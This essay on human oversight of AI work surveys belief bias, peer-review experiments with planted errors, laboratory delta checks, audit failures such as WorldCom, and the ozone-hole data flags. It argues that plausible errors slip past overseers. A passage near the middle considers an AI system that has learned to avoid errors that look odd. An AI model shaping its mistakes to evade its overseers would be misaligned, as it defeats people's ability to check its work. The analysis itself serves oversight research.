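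Suppose an examiner marks each argument for how convincing it is and passes those above a set mark. Valid arguments average 60 and invalid ones 50, and both sets of marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With a pass mark of 63, the examiner passes 38% of the valid arguments and 10% of the invalid ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. With a pass mark of 42, the examiner passes 96% and 79%, and the gap shrinks to 17 points. The examiner is as good at marking as before, but so many invalid arguments now pass that the pass rate for valid ones can't be much higher. The same limit applies to Experiment 1 at Plymouth, where 22 of 24 students accepted the invalid argument, so at most two more could accept the valid one.

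Dube and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each verdict, which let them estimate accuracy at several pass marks instead of one. They concluded that belief bias is purely a change in the pass mark. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) reached a similar view in *Belief bias is response bias*, after comparing groups that judged more or less believable conclusions. People required less evidence to call an argument valid when they believed its conclusion, but were no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

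Trippas and colleagues (2013) only partly agreed. According to the summary in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, they too found that belief consistently shifts the pass mark for accepting an argument, but that it also affects accuracy in people of higher cognitive ability, with complex syllogisms, and when there is no time limit. Organisations would like experts to review AI work under these same conditions. These conditions also leave a person some spare capacity for checking and a choice about where to use it, so it makes sense that selective scrutiny would appear there first.

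The dispute affects whether stricter standards for plausible work would help. If belief only lowers the overseer's standard for accepting an argument, the overseer sees a plausible argument's weaknesses as clearly as any other argument's but is too forgiving about them. Stricter standards would then catch more errors but also reject more good work. If belief makes the overseer check less, stricter standards would not help much, because the overseer never finds the flaw. Verdicts on syllogisms don't distinguish these cases very well. A better test is to put a definite mistake in a piece of work and count how many readers report it.

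Knowing the answer also affects how people judge someone else's reasoning. In the experiments in *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, participants rated how reasonable a fictitious person's decision was, given the information that person had. The participants knew whether the decision had turned out to be factually correct, which the fictitious person did not. This knowledge influenced their ratings, though they should have ignored it. An overseer with a reference answer is in a similar position and could easily give good marks to bad reasoning that reached the right answer.

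### Referees and an impossible sample

Scientific journals ask other researchers, called referees, to advise on whether to publish a paper. This is probably the closest established practice to expert oversight of AI work. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, explains that referees judge a study's plausibility, rigour and coherence from indirect signals, including how well it fits existing knowledge, and do not normally replicate or reanalyse it. So refereeing mixes a check of the conclusion with a check of the reasoning, and a few researchers have tested how much the first affects the second.

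In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short paper about a fictitious experiment to 75 referees for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. At the time, some psychologists were arguing that rewarding children for an activity could reduce their interest in it once the rewards stopped. Behaviourists, who relied on rewards in classrooms, strongly denied this. In the experiment, one group of preschool children received toys for solving puzzles, and the researchers looked at how much they played with the puzzles afterwards.

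Every referee got the same introduction and description of the method. Some saw a graph in which the rewarded children played more than the others at the end, a result behaviourists would welcome. For others, Mahoney swapped the labels on two of the curves, so the same data showed rewards doing harm. A third group saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted as favouring rewards for one group and as counting against them for the other.

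The 67 referees who replied rated the paper on scales from 0 to 6. They gave the method an average of 4.2 when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were unwelcome. Publication recommendations fell from 3.2 to 1.8, roughly from acceptance with revisions to between major revision and rejection. One referee called the welcome version "a very fine study". Another, who had the unwelcome version, complained of "so many problems" that it was hard to know where to begin.

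These are opinions, and referees with a different view of the field might defend them. But the paper also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. According to the method section, the researchers had randomly divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Referees who saw results also saw a table with data for twelve children, so they had a second chance to notice the mistake.

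| What the referee read | Referees who noticed the contradiction |
|---|---|
| Welcome results | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Unwelcome results | 10 of 14 (71.4%) |
| No results | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |
| Ambiguous results, welcome discussion | 7 of 13 (53.8%) |
| Ambiguous results, unwelcome discussion | 4 of 14 (28.6%) |

This looks very much like selective scrutiny. The problem, that eight children can't be split into groups of three, has nothing to do with how rewards affect them, yet referees who disliked the results were nearly three times as likely to report it as those who liked them. The referees who were shown no results are harder to compare because they saw only one sign of the problem. If anything, this makes the referees who liked the results look worse, because they saw two signs and still reported it less often than the referees who saw one.

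The groups were tiny, though. If one more referee with welcome results had spotted the mistake, the difference between 25% and 71.4% would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. In the two groups with ambiguous results, more referees noticed the mistake when the discussion supported their own position, although selective scrutiny would predict fewer. Perhaps a favorable discussion of unconvincing data made them suspicious, or perhaps the difference was due to chance. A referee might also notice a small inconsistency but mention it only when looking for reasons to reject the paper, in which case the counts measure reporting as much as noticing.

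The referees did not realize how subjective their ratings were. Mahoney asked them afterwards to predict how closely they would agree with each other, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For their ratings of the method's quality, they predicted 0.69 on average, but the actual figure was 0.03.

### Errors planted on purpose

Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues (2010) ran a much larger test. They wrote a report of a fictitious trial comparing two ways of giving antibiotics around joint replacements and spinal surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half also received antibiotics for another 24 hours. In one version of the report, one treatment worked better, while in the other there was no difference. The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five deliberate errors, which, according to Science News'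 *Journal bias*, only a trained reviewer reading carefully would be likely to find.

Two orthopaedic journals sent 238 reviewers either a version of a report with a positive result or a version that found no difference, and 210 returned reviews. Reviewers of the positive version found an average of 0.41 errors, compared with 0.85 for reviewers of the no-difference version. They also scored the methods section higher (8.24 compared with 7.53), although it was identical in both versions. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary for science editors, lists both differences. Of the reviewers who read each version, 97.3% recommended publishing the positive one and 80% recommended publishing the no-difference one.

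The reviewers had agreed to take part in a study and knew that a test paper might arrive during the year, but not which paper it was. Even so, both groups missed most of the planted errors. Reviewers of the less attractive version found an average of 0.85 out of five, missing 83%, and reviewers of the positive version missed about 92%.

Other journals' reviewers miss most planted errors too. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, three test papers with nine major errors of method in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Short training courses made little difference. The error they found most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, reported by over 60% of reviewers who rejected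 a paper and fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers who liked a paper may have looked less hard, but it is just as possible that finding the error led reviewers to reject it.

An expert cannot be relied on to catch errors in reasoning, even when nothing about the conclusion discourages checking. Reviewers in Emerson's trial caught a small share of the errors to begin with, and roughly half that share when the result was attractive. If an organisation sends AI work to an expert and hears no objections, it has weaker evidence that the work is sound than it might think.

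### What skeptics made of telepathy

The same result can be plausible to one expert and absurd to another, and Koehler (1993) used this to separate the effect of a result from the effect of the reader's beliefs. Ersby (2013) recounts in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* that Koehler sent descriptions of a hypothetical telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 members of skeptical organisations. In this kind of experiment, called a ganzfeld experiment, a person in mild sensory deprivation tries to pick up an image that someone elsewhere is concentrating on. In some versions the experiment found evidence of telepathy, and in others it did not. Koehler also varied the quality of the work, such as whether the judges knew the right answer and how well the experiment kept the two people apart.

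About 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the skeptics replied. Both groups gave better ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the skeptics, though the difference was only marginally significant. Both groups' written comments revealed less, because most were negative and good experiments did not attract significantly fewer criticisms than poor ones. Readers seemed to have a stock of objections they could use against almost any study.

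*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes another experiment, in which Koehler gave people beliefs about two fictitious issues before showing them evidence. Participants rated studies more highly when the studies agreed with these beliefs, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were strong. Since the issues were fictitious, the participants could not have been defending a career or a political position.

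Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) had found much the same with students who supported or opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two fictitious studies, one showing that executions deterred murder and one showing that they did not. One study compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after a change in the law. The researchers swapped the two methods' results for half of the students. Students preferred whichever study supported their side, regardless of the method. One supporter of the death penalty praised the careful selection of states when the comparison showed a deterrent effect, and another found "too many flaws" in the selection when it showed none.

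All of these readers commented on the method in detail, so they would have felt they were checking the reasoning. MacCoun also reports that asking people to be unbiased did not reduce the effect, but it disappeared when researchers asked them to consider how they would have judged the same study with the opposite results.

In an experiment described by Watts in Times Higher Education, Ernst, Resch and Garrow sent academics one of two versions of a sound but fictitious trial of an appetite suppressant. In one version the drug was hydroxycitrate, a conventional remedy, and in the other it was homeopathic sulphur. Reviewers rated the homeopathic study as significantly less important, but none of their scores for eight separate aspects of the paper, such as its method, discussion and reliability, differed significantly between the versions.

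These reviewers apparently looked for specific faults, found no more in one version than in the other, and still trusted the homeopathic result less. This is closer to raising the standard for acceptance than to changing how they checked. Garrow was surprised that the overall ratings differed so little, and thought a sound trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of publication. So experts can evaluate the method of an implausible study fairly. But the experiment had no planted errors, so we can't tell from it whether the homeopathic version made reviewers more alert to mistakes.

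### Small samples and weaker effects

Later work on referees has tended to find smaller biases. Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, added a fictitious abstract to the submissions for a psychology conference. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, reports that the 127 reviewers rated it about one point higher out of ten when its result was statistically significant. The difference was itself barely significant (p = 0.039), and the researchers thought it unlikely to have much effect on which submissions were accepted. Reviewers of a 300-word abstract have little to judge apart from the result, which should make the bias larger. But the conference's organisers were unusually committed to reforming scientific practice, and reviewers may have been on guard against this bias.

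Journals also check papers at more than one stage. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, studied journal submissions and found that referees favoured statistically significant results. But editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results before sending them to referees. Overall, the review process hardly changed the distribution of test statistics. An AI agent's work often has only one overseer, so nothing offsets any bias that person has.

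These two studies show that the effect on verdicts can be modest, but neither measured whether referees found errors, so they add nothing to what Mahoney and Emerson found about checking. Other experiments measured scrutiny more directly and found a difference. MacCoun describes a study by Ditto and Lopez (1992) in which students tested themselves for a fictitious enzyme that they believed could be dangerous. Those who tested positive were more than twice as likely to repeat the test. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent more effort examining arguments that contradicted their beliefs, especially if they had strong emotional convictions. The bias in ratings is also hard to reproduce among people with moderate views, so an overseer with only a vague idea of what the answer should be might read ordinary and surprising work in much the same way.

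### Welcome results and plausible ones

Plausibility depends on what an overseer expects, but several of these experiments are about what people want. Mahoney's behaviourists expected rewards to work, and their own methods depended on it. The students with the worrying test result wanted it to be wrong. In Emerson's trial, surgeons were still debating which antibiotic regimen was better, so a positive result was more interesting than a negative one but not obviously more believable. If wishes cause most of the bias, the experiments may exaggerate the danger for an overseer who has no stake in the answer.

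The syllogism experiments suggest that expecting a conclusion to be true is enough to change how people check the argument for it, since the participants at Plymouth Polytechnic had little to gain from conclusions about police dogs or vitamin tablets. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman found something similar when they asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading it. When the study confirmed their prediction, people rated its method more highly and found its results more obvious, important and interesting.

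Many overseers do have a stake in the conclusion. A programmer who wants to go home would like the AI's code to work, and a researcher would like the AI's analysis to support their hypothesis. In these cases, as with the behaviourists, the answer they expect is often the one they want, so both biases favour the same conclusion.

### When it is reasonable to trust a surprising study less

Some of what looks like bias may be sound judgement. By Hume's reasoning, a skeptic with good grounds for thinking telepathy extremely unlikely should suspect a flaw that the report does not mention, such as a wall that let sound through. The skeptic can then reasonably rate the experiment's quality lower.

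MacCoun accepts that people with different prior beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data, and that they can reasonably demand more or less evidence depending on how bad a mistake would be. If accepting a wrong result is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, a sensible person accepts a result only when at least 90% sure it is right. But MacCoun argues that none of this justifies weighing the evidence itself differently. A study's data should count for as much as they would if they had come out the other way. In much of the research, the bias seems to be in how people weigh the evidence.

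Reviewers have even less excuse for missing the errors that Mahoney and Emerson counted. A contradiction in a manuscript is an error whatever the study found, and eight is not divisible by three whatever a reviewer believes about rewards. The only defence left is that reviewers have limited time and should spend it where errors are most likely. That policy would be sensible if most wrong results looked wrong, but it is a bad one when an AI system has already learned to avoid the errors that look odd.

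Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors, of which only 20 look implausible to its overseer. The overseer reads everything but catches errors at the same rates as Mahoney's referees, who reported a typing mistake 71% of the time in work they distrusted and 25% of the time in work they liked. The overseer then finds about 14 of the 20 implausible errors and 20 of the 80 plausible ones. Of the 66 errors missed, 60 look plausible. These rates come from 26 referees and a single mistake, so the example is only an illustration. If the overseer read all the work as those referees read the papers they distrusted, only about 29 errors would get through, and all 37 of the additional errors caught would be in work that had looked fine.

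## Rules that flag implausible values: laboratories, audits and satellite data

A referee's sense of plausibility is hard to measure because it is unwritten, but some professions use written rules. A hospital laboratory's computer flags a blood result that differs too much from the patient's last one, an auditor investigates a balance that is too far from a forecast, and satellite software marks readings below a set value. These are conclusion checks, since they compare a result with what somebody expected, without examining how it was produced. But a written rule always gives the same answer for the same data, so anyone can run it on results with known errors and count how many it catches.

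Somebody sets an expected range, a computer flags new values outside it, and somebody decides what to do with the flagged values. The range usually comes from past data. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, calculated the percentage change between consecutive results from the same patients for 19 blood quantities. They set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles, so a change counts as doubtful if it is among the lowest or highest 5%. Limits like these flag about one ordinary result in ten, however few errors the laboratory makes. Whoever sets the range therefore chooses the false-alarm rate, but the detection rate depends on what the errors turn out to look like.

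### Swapped blood samples

A delta check compares a patient's result with their previous one. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* traces the method to a 1974 proposal by Nosanchuk and Gottman for finding misidentified specimens. If a tube has the wrong patient's name on it, the laboratory can measure the blood perfectly and still send the doctor a wrong result. If a patient's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, is measured at 70 micromoles per litre on Monday and 180 on Wednesday, the patient's kidneys may be failing, or the blood may be someone else's.

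Ovens and Naugler (2012), in *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century*, measured how often the check catches a swap. For each of five substances, they took more than 8,000 pairs of results from hospital patients in Calgary, with the tests in each pair at most 96 hours apart. A program then exchanged the second results of randomly chosen patients until 1% of the pairs were wrong. Ovens and Naugler applied six published versions of the delta check and repeated the procedure ten times. The table shows their results for the simplest version, which uses percentage change, and for the version that caught the most swaps. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, and the final one assumes one swap per 1,000 samples.

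| Test and limit | Swaps flagged (d) | Correct results flagged (h) | d/h | Flagged results that are swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium, 20% change | 18.6% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| Sodium, 5% change | 11.2% | 1.3% | 8.6 | 0.9% |
| Chloride, 7% change | 10.5% | 1.0% | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| Bicarbonate, 35% change | 8.5% | 1.3% | 6.5 | 0.7% |
| Creatinine, 50% change | 26.0% | 2.2% | 11.8 | 1.2% |
| Creatinine, change per day | 82.8% | 50.0% | 1.7 | 0.2% |

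Four of the five substances are poor indicators of swaps because the body keeps them within narrow limits. Most people have similar sodium levels, so another patient's result usually looks normal. Creatinine varies more between people because it depends on muscle mass as well as the kidneys. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, from the Croatian Society of Medical Biochemistry and Laboratory Medicine, therefore advises laboratories to use delta checks only for frequently ordered tests whose results vary much less within a person than between people.

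Even with the best rule in the table, almost all alarms are false. In a million samples with 1,000 swaps, the 50% creatinine rule flags 260 of the swaps and about 22,000 correct results. An alarm makes the odds of a swap nearly 12 times higher, but those odds start at only 1 to 999. The more sensitive creatinine rule catches 828 of the swaps but also flags half of all the correct results.

Ovens and Naugler's own estimate is more favorable. It combines the highest detection rate they found with one of the lowest false-alarm rates, although no single check has both. If one sample in 100 were a swap, 58% of this hypothetical check's alarms would be correct. That share would fall to 12% at one in 1,000 and 1.4% at one in 10,000. Bar codes and automated handling have made swaps rarer, so an alarm is less likely to be correct than it was in the 1970s, even where the rule has not changed. An overseer's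 alarms likewise become less reliable when an AI system becomes more accurate.

A better rule helps, but it still misses some errors and can raise many false alarms. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, trained machine-learning models to spot swapped blood samples from changes in up to nine blood-count values at once. They started with almost 800,000 samples from a German hospital and simulated swaps between patients on the same ward on the same day. About half the sample pairs they trained and tested on were swaps, and their best models classified about 94% of pairs correctly. At a more realistic rate of one swap in 200, the model using eight values could catch 80% of swaps, but only 19% of its alarms would be true. A stricter alarm threshold would raise that share to 42%, but the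 model would then catch only half the swaps. In the simpler models, whose errors they could plot, the missed swaps tended to show only small changes, probably because the two patients had similar blood counts.

### What laboratories do with the alarms

These figures come from simulations, in which the researchers know where all the errors are. *Delta check practices and outcomes*, by Schifman, Talbert and Souers, covers 6,541 real alarms from 4,505 testing episodes at 49 laboratories. In 94% of the episodes, according to Ford (2015) in CAP Today, staff neither changed a result nor suspected a problem. They identified 240 problems, only 11 of which were misidentified specimens. Interference from burst red blood cells, fat or bile pigment and contamination by fluid from a drip were both more common.

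Sodium and potassium do much better in this survey than in the Calgary simulation. When staff investigated an alarm, they found a problem 14% of the time for potassium and 11.9% for sodium, but only 2.5% for creatinine, which had been the best at revealing swaps. A drip can easily push a patient's sodium outside its narrow range, but a swap with another patient's sample usually doesn't. A rule's detection rate therefore applies to one kind of error, and a laboratory that adopted the rule to catch swaps could be satisfied with it because it catches other errors. The survey covered only episodes with an alarm, so it doesn't measure how many errors the rules missed.

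In most laboratories, staff typically responded to an alarm by reviewing the patient's clinical details or repeating the test. But a quarter of the laboratories took no action on at least 36% of alarms, and a tenth left almost 80% or more uninvestigated. Schifman thinks a laboratory should always act on an alarm. Staff understandably don't, since about 19 in 20 episodes come to nothing. Sürmeli and colleagues worry that their own model would have the same effect, with staff learning to ignore its correct alarms along with the false ones.

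When staff did investigate, they usually examined only the new specimen. A delta check compares a new result with an earlier one, and either could be wrong. The earlier specimen caused 23.8% of the problems, yet laboratories checked current specimens 36 times as often as previous ones. Schifman suspects this is because old specimens are inconvenient to retrieve. In effect, staff were treating the older result as the standard. An overseer can make the same mistake when an AI system's answer conflicts with an accepted figure, by rechecking only the answer.

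### Auditors and expected balances

Auditors also compare new figures with old ones. To judge whether a company's accounts contain serious errors, they use two main kinds of evidence. In a test of details, the auditor picks individual transactions and compares them with invoices, contracts or bank records. In an analytical procedure, the auditor predicts a balance and investigates if the reported figure is too far from the prediction. For example, a landlord who lets 100 flats at £1,000 a month each should have rental income of about £1.2 million a year. If the accounts show £1.18 million, the auditor will probably assume that a few flats stood empty and accept the figure, but would ask for an explanation if they showed £1.5 million.

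A test of details is close to a reasoning check, because the auditor traces a figure back to its source. An analytical procedure is a conclusion check, and the American auditing standard comes close to defining it as one. *Detecting Fraud with Analytical Procedures* (Veno, 2025) explains that the standard describes evaluating financial information by analysing "plausible relationships".

Auditors have claimed since the early 1980s that analytical procedures are the first to identify more than 40% of all errors. Wright points out in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that such studies have mostly looked at errors that auditors detected, on the assumption that few others remain or that the others are similar, so the 40% is not a detection rate. If auditors find 100 errors, 40 of them through analytical procedures, and miss another 300, the analytical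 procedures have caught 10% of the errors. An organisation that records how its reviewers found each fault in an AI system's work will have the same problem, since its records can't include the faults that nobody found.

As in the laboratories, simulation avoids this problem. Law and Willett, in *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, used computer experiments to measure both missed errors and false alarms. Noisier accounts made the procedures less effective, although a more detailed model of how the figures arose seemed to offset some of the loss. For example, if a landlord's rents vary a lot from month to month, the auditor has to accept a wider range of totals and will miss more errors, but knowing which flats were empty allows the auditor to narrow the range.

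Unlike a program that simulates errors, someone committing fraud can choose figures the auditor expects. The American telecommunications company WorldCom did this in 2001. Its largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other companies to carry its calls and data. Executives moved billions of dollars of these costs out of expenses and recorded them as assets, as if the company had bought equipment. According to the *Report of Investigation* commissioned by a committee of WorldCom's board, the company reported quarter after quarter that line costs were about 42% of revenue, when the true figure was typically above 50%. In the second quarter of 2001 it reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million. Without the $560 million it had wrongly moved, it would have reported a loss of $401 million.

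WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen, looked for unusual changes from one quarter to the next, or between the same quarters of different years, partly by using software. The fraud was meant to keep line costs consistent with earlier periods, so there were few such changes to find. In February 2002, Andersen told the board's audit committee that the company's process for estimating line costs was effective. It noted in support that line costs had stayed flat at 41.9% of revenue, according to WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)*.

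The investigators thought the flat ratio should have raised questions, because the whole industry was in trouble. They criticised Andersen for being "comforted by the absence of variances". Under Millican's version of Hume's argument, the odds of error depend on how likely false accounts are to contain this particular figure. An honest mistake could have produced almost any ratio, but fraudsters who wanted 42% could make the accounts show it, so a figure that exactly matches expectations is no longer reassuring once fraud is a serious possibility.

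A closer look at the entries exposed the scheme. In May 2002 Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, brought forward a planned review of capital spending and found questionable transfers. Many of the entries were large round sums with no supporting documents, including one of exactly $560,000,000. Andersen had repeatedly asked for access to the computerised ledger that contained them, and had accepted WorldCom's refusals. It had also made mistakes with its software, for instance by comparing one part of the company with the whole. Since Andersen's staff would not speak to the investigators, it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the method and how much to carelessness. But even if Andersen had used the software carefully, it would still have been comparing false figures with other false figures.

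### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply in the southern spring. A NASA satellite, Nimbus-7, had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978, which raised the question of how NASA had missed the drop. The popular explanation is that NASA's software discarded very low readings as errors.

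The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing this story but could not find anyone with evidence for it, so he asked NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) includes the reply from Richard McPeters, who ran NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters blamed the story on a colleague who had given a wrong answer in a television interview. He wrote that the software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, as possibly wrong, rather than simply discarding it. The limit was reasonable, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. In the summer of 1984, the team processed the readings for October 1983 and saw a sudden increase in flags.

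A later account gives the popular version a little support. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain that the software estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range. They acknowledge that this caused a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica, so at first the software produced no usable figures for part of the hole. But the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They then extended the range by extrapolating from the two lowest profiles, and the low ozone values appeared.

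Checking whether the values were real caused the longer delay. As RealClimate (2017) notes, scientists who see a jump in odd readings almost always suspect the sensor first, but the satellite's readings for the rest of the world looked normal. The team compared its figures with those from a South Pole ground station with a good record. The station reported about 300 units where the satellite reported less than 180, but the station's figures were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. Halley Bay's figures would have supported the satellite, but they were not in the international archive.

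In the ozone case, NASA responded to the alarm as it should have, by seeking independent evidence. That evidence contained an error, but nobody had a reason to look for it because a reading of 300 seemed ordinary. Scientists therefore doubted the satellite's readings, which were correct but looked wrong. New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984. The team submitted a summary to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared, but did not present the results until August 1985.

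If the software had discarded the low readings, there would have been nothing to confirm. The satellite made about 50 million measurements a year, and transmission errors or instrument noise were bound to corrupt some of them. An earlier satellite had occasionally recorded very low ozone over Antarctica in the 1970s, and scientists could not tell whether those values were real. A single low reading is most likely a fault, so vetoing each one separately would have seemed sensible, but it would have removed them all. Many low readings in the same region and season are much harder to explain as faults, and people can see that pattern only if the software keeps the readings.

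Flagging preserves the evidence only if later users keep the flagged values. A scientist who downloads satellite data and keeps only the best-quality readings has discarded the flagged ones, whatever the software's designers intended. In a laboratory, by contrast, if nobody acts on the alarm, the doctor may receive the suspect result as if it had passed.

### What a written rule adds, and what it still misses

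Rules seem to be better than people at this sort of check. In *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), laboratory staff reviewed 500 sets of electrolyte, urea and creatinine results, some of which contained simulated swaps. They judged 77.8% of them correctly, compared with 86.5% for a simple decision tree and 92.1% for a neural network on a larger set of the same data. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*, a 2024 review, describes another experiment with simulated laboratory errors, where a statistical model did better than 7 of 11 experts and no worse than the rest. The people in both experiments were doing an unusual exercise with only a few numbers to go on, whereas at work they might also know, for example, that a patient had just had a transfusion.

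A rule also applies the same threshold every time and, unlike Mahoney's referees, has no stake in the answer. If it raises too many false alarms, the laboratory can widen the limits and measure how many more errors it misses. The frequency of alarms can also help reveal a faulty instrument. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* describes a system that tracks the share of recent results failing a delta check and warns of an instrument fault if that share goes outside its limits three times in a row. NASA's team did essentially the same thing when it noticed the increase in flags. Someone who judges results by whether they feel odd has no such record, and may not notice that they have been surprised more often this month than last.

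These rules don't catch errors inside the expected range. Narrowing the range catches some of them but soon flags far more correct results. *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* reports accuracies of only 0.50 to 0.81 for the best limits it found for 57 tests, where 0.50 is about as good as tossing a coin. If two patients both have a sodium level of 140, neither a limit on sodium nor an experienced doctor looking at the number would detect that someone swapped their samples.

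AHRQ PSNet's *Right Patient, Wrong Sample* reports that staff detect 85% of mislabelled specimens before releasing a result, mostly by comparing the identifying details on the specimen with those on the request form when it arrives. This comparison works just as well when the blood looks normal, but it can't catch a tube that holds someone else's blood if the label matches the form. The 85% presumably leaves out errors that nobody discovered. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.15 detected and 3.17 undetected cases of blood under the wrong name per 1,000 samples. If that is right, nearly three quarters of these errors get past both the name check and the delta check.

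## Correct results that looked wrong, and wrong ones that looked ordinary

A laboratory computer compares each result with written limits. An expert judging an AI system relies instead on limits learned from experience, which may not fit a system that does things no person has done.

### A Go move, an eye photograph and a chess move

On 10 March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, won its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a way professionals avoid because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. One commentator on the English broadcast called it a very strange move, and the other had thought it was a mistake. The part of AlphaGo that predicts human play put the chance of a human choosing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost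 to AlphaGo the previous autumn, also found it odd at first, then beautiful once he saw how it worked with stones elsewhere on the board.

Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee found a brilliant move and AlphaGo misjudged the position. It then played several more moves that looked like mistakes, which they were, and lost the game. A commentator relying on instinct would have judged these moves correctly, after misjudging the program's play on Thursday.

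In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google and its sister company Verily reported in Nature Biomedical Engineering that a neural network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, it identified which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors, who study such photographs every day, could not do this, so a specialist might well have suspected contaminated data. But the patients' records gave their sex, so Poplin's team could test the network on thousands of people whose photographs had not been used to train it, and establish that it was right before anyone understood how it worked. A group working with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London got a similar result in 2021.

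People can also mistake an error for depth. In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won the first game of a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Near the end, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move with no obvious purpose. Kasparov's team decided that the machine must have calculated 20 or more moves ahead and found that the natural alternative also lost. Years later Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had stopped the program from choosing a move, so it had picked one at random. Kasparov resigned the next game in a position he could probably have drawn. Silver suspects that the imaginary calculation had unnerved him, though nobody can establish that. Kasparov noticed that the rook move was odd, but he explained it away because he already believed that the machine was strong.

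### Which results of 2026 specialists had expected

Mathematicians write down many of their expectations as conjectures, which are statements they think are true but have not proved. AI systems settled many of these in 2026, so we can compare the answers with what specialists had believed.

| Result | What most specialists had expected | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses are false | The opposite | Nobody had found a much faster algorithm |
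| The exponential-time hypothesis is false | The opposite | Nobody had found a much faster algorithm |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | The opposite | Eighty years without a counterexample |
| Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist | The same | Numerical checks |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | The same | Trillions of numerical checks |

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent to any fixed number below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis was the same kind of claim, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both. An internal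 Anthropic model had found the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The new algorithms take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

About two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written down why he believed the two hypotheses. He published the draft in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), saying that its being dated was the point. The draft calls the 3SUM conjecture "widely believed" but gives only two reasons for believing it. The first is that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which Gasarch thought worth noting although it was not mathematical evidence. The second is that it was his opinion. He had a further reason to believe the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP. A fast algorithm for one problem, SAT, would give fast algorithms for every problem in the huge class NP, and that seems too good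 to be true. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to have faster algorithms if and only if 3SUM does, and he regretted that there was no stronger theorem to support his belief.

Failed searches are also weak evidence against an improvement this small. For a list of a billion numbers, n² and n^1.9992 differ by less than 2%. If only the exponents mattered, the list would need about 10^376 numbers for the new method to halve the work. So nobody could have discovered the faster algorithm by noticing that a program ran quickly, and nobody can confirm it now by timing one. Specialists had plenty of experience with 3SUM, but it would have been much the same whether the hypothesis was true or false, just as Hume's Indian prince would have seen only warm water whether or not water freezes in the cold.

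The specialists also differed in what they expected. The result refuted three related conjectures along with 3SUM, and Vassilevska Williams had been convinced since 2019 that those three were false. She told many of her students so. She and one of those students, Shyan Akmal, tried the approach that the Anthropic model later used, but with the wrong algebraic ingredients, and his notes had gone unused since March 2023. She knew the most about this area and would have found the result less implausible than her colleagues did.

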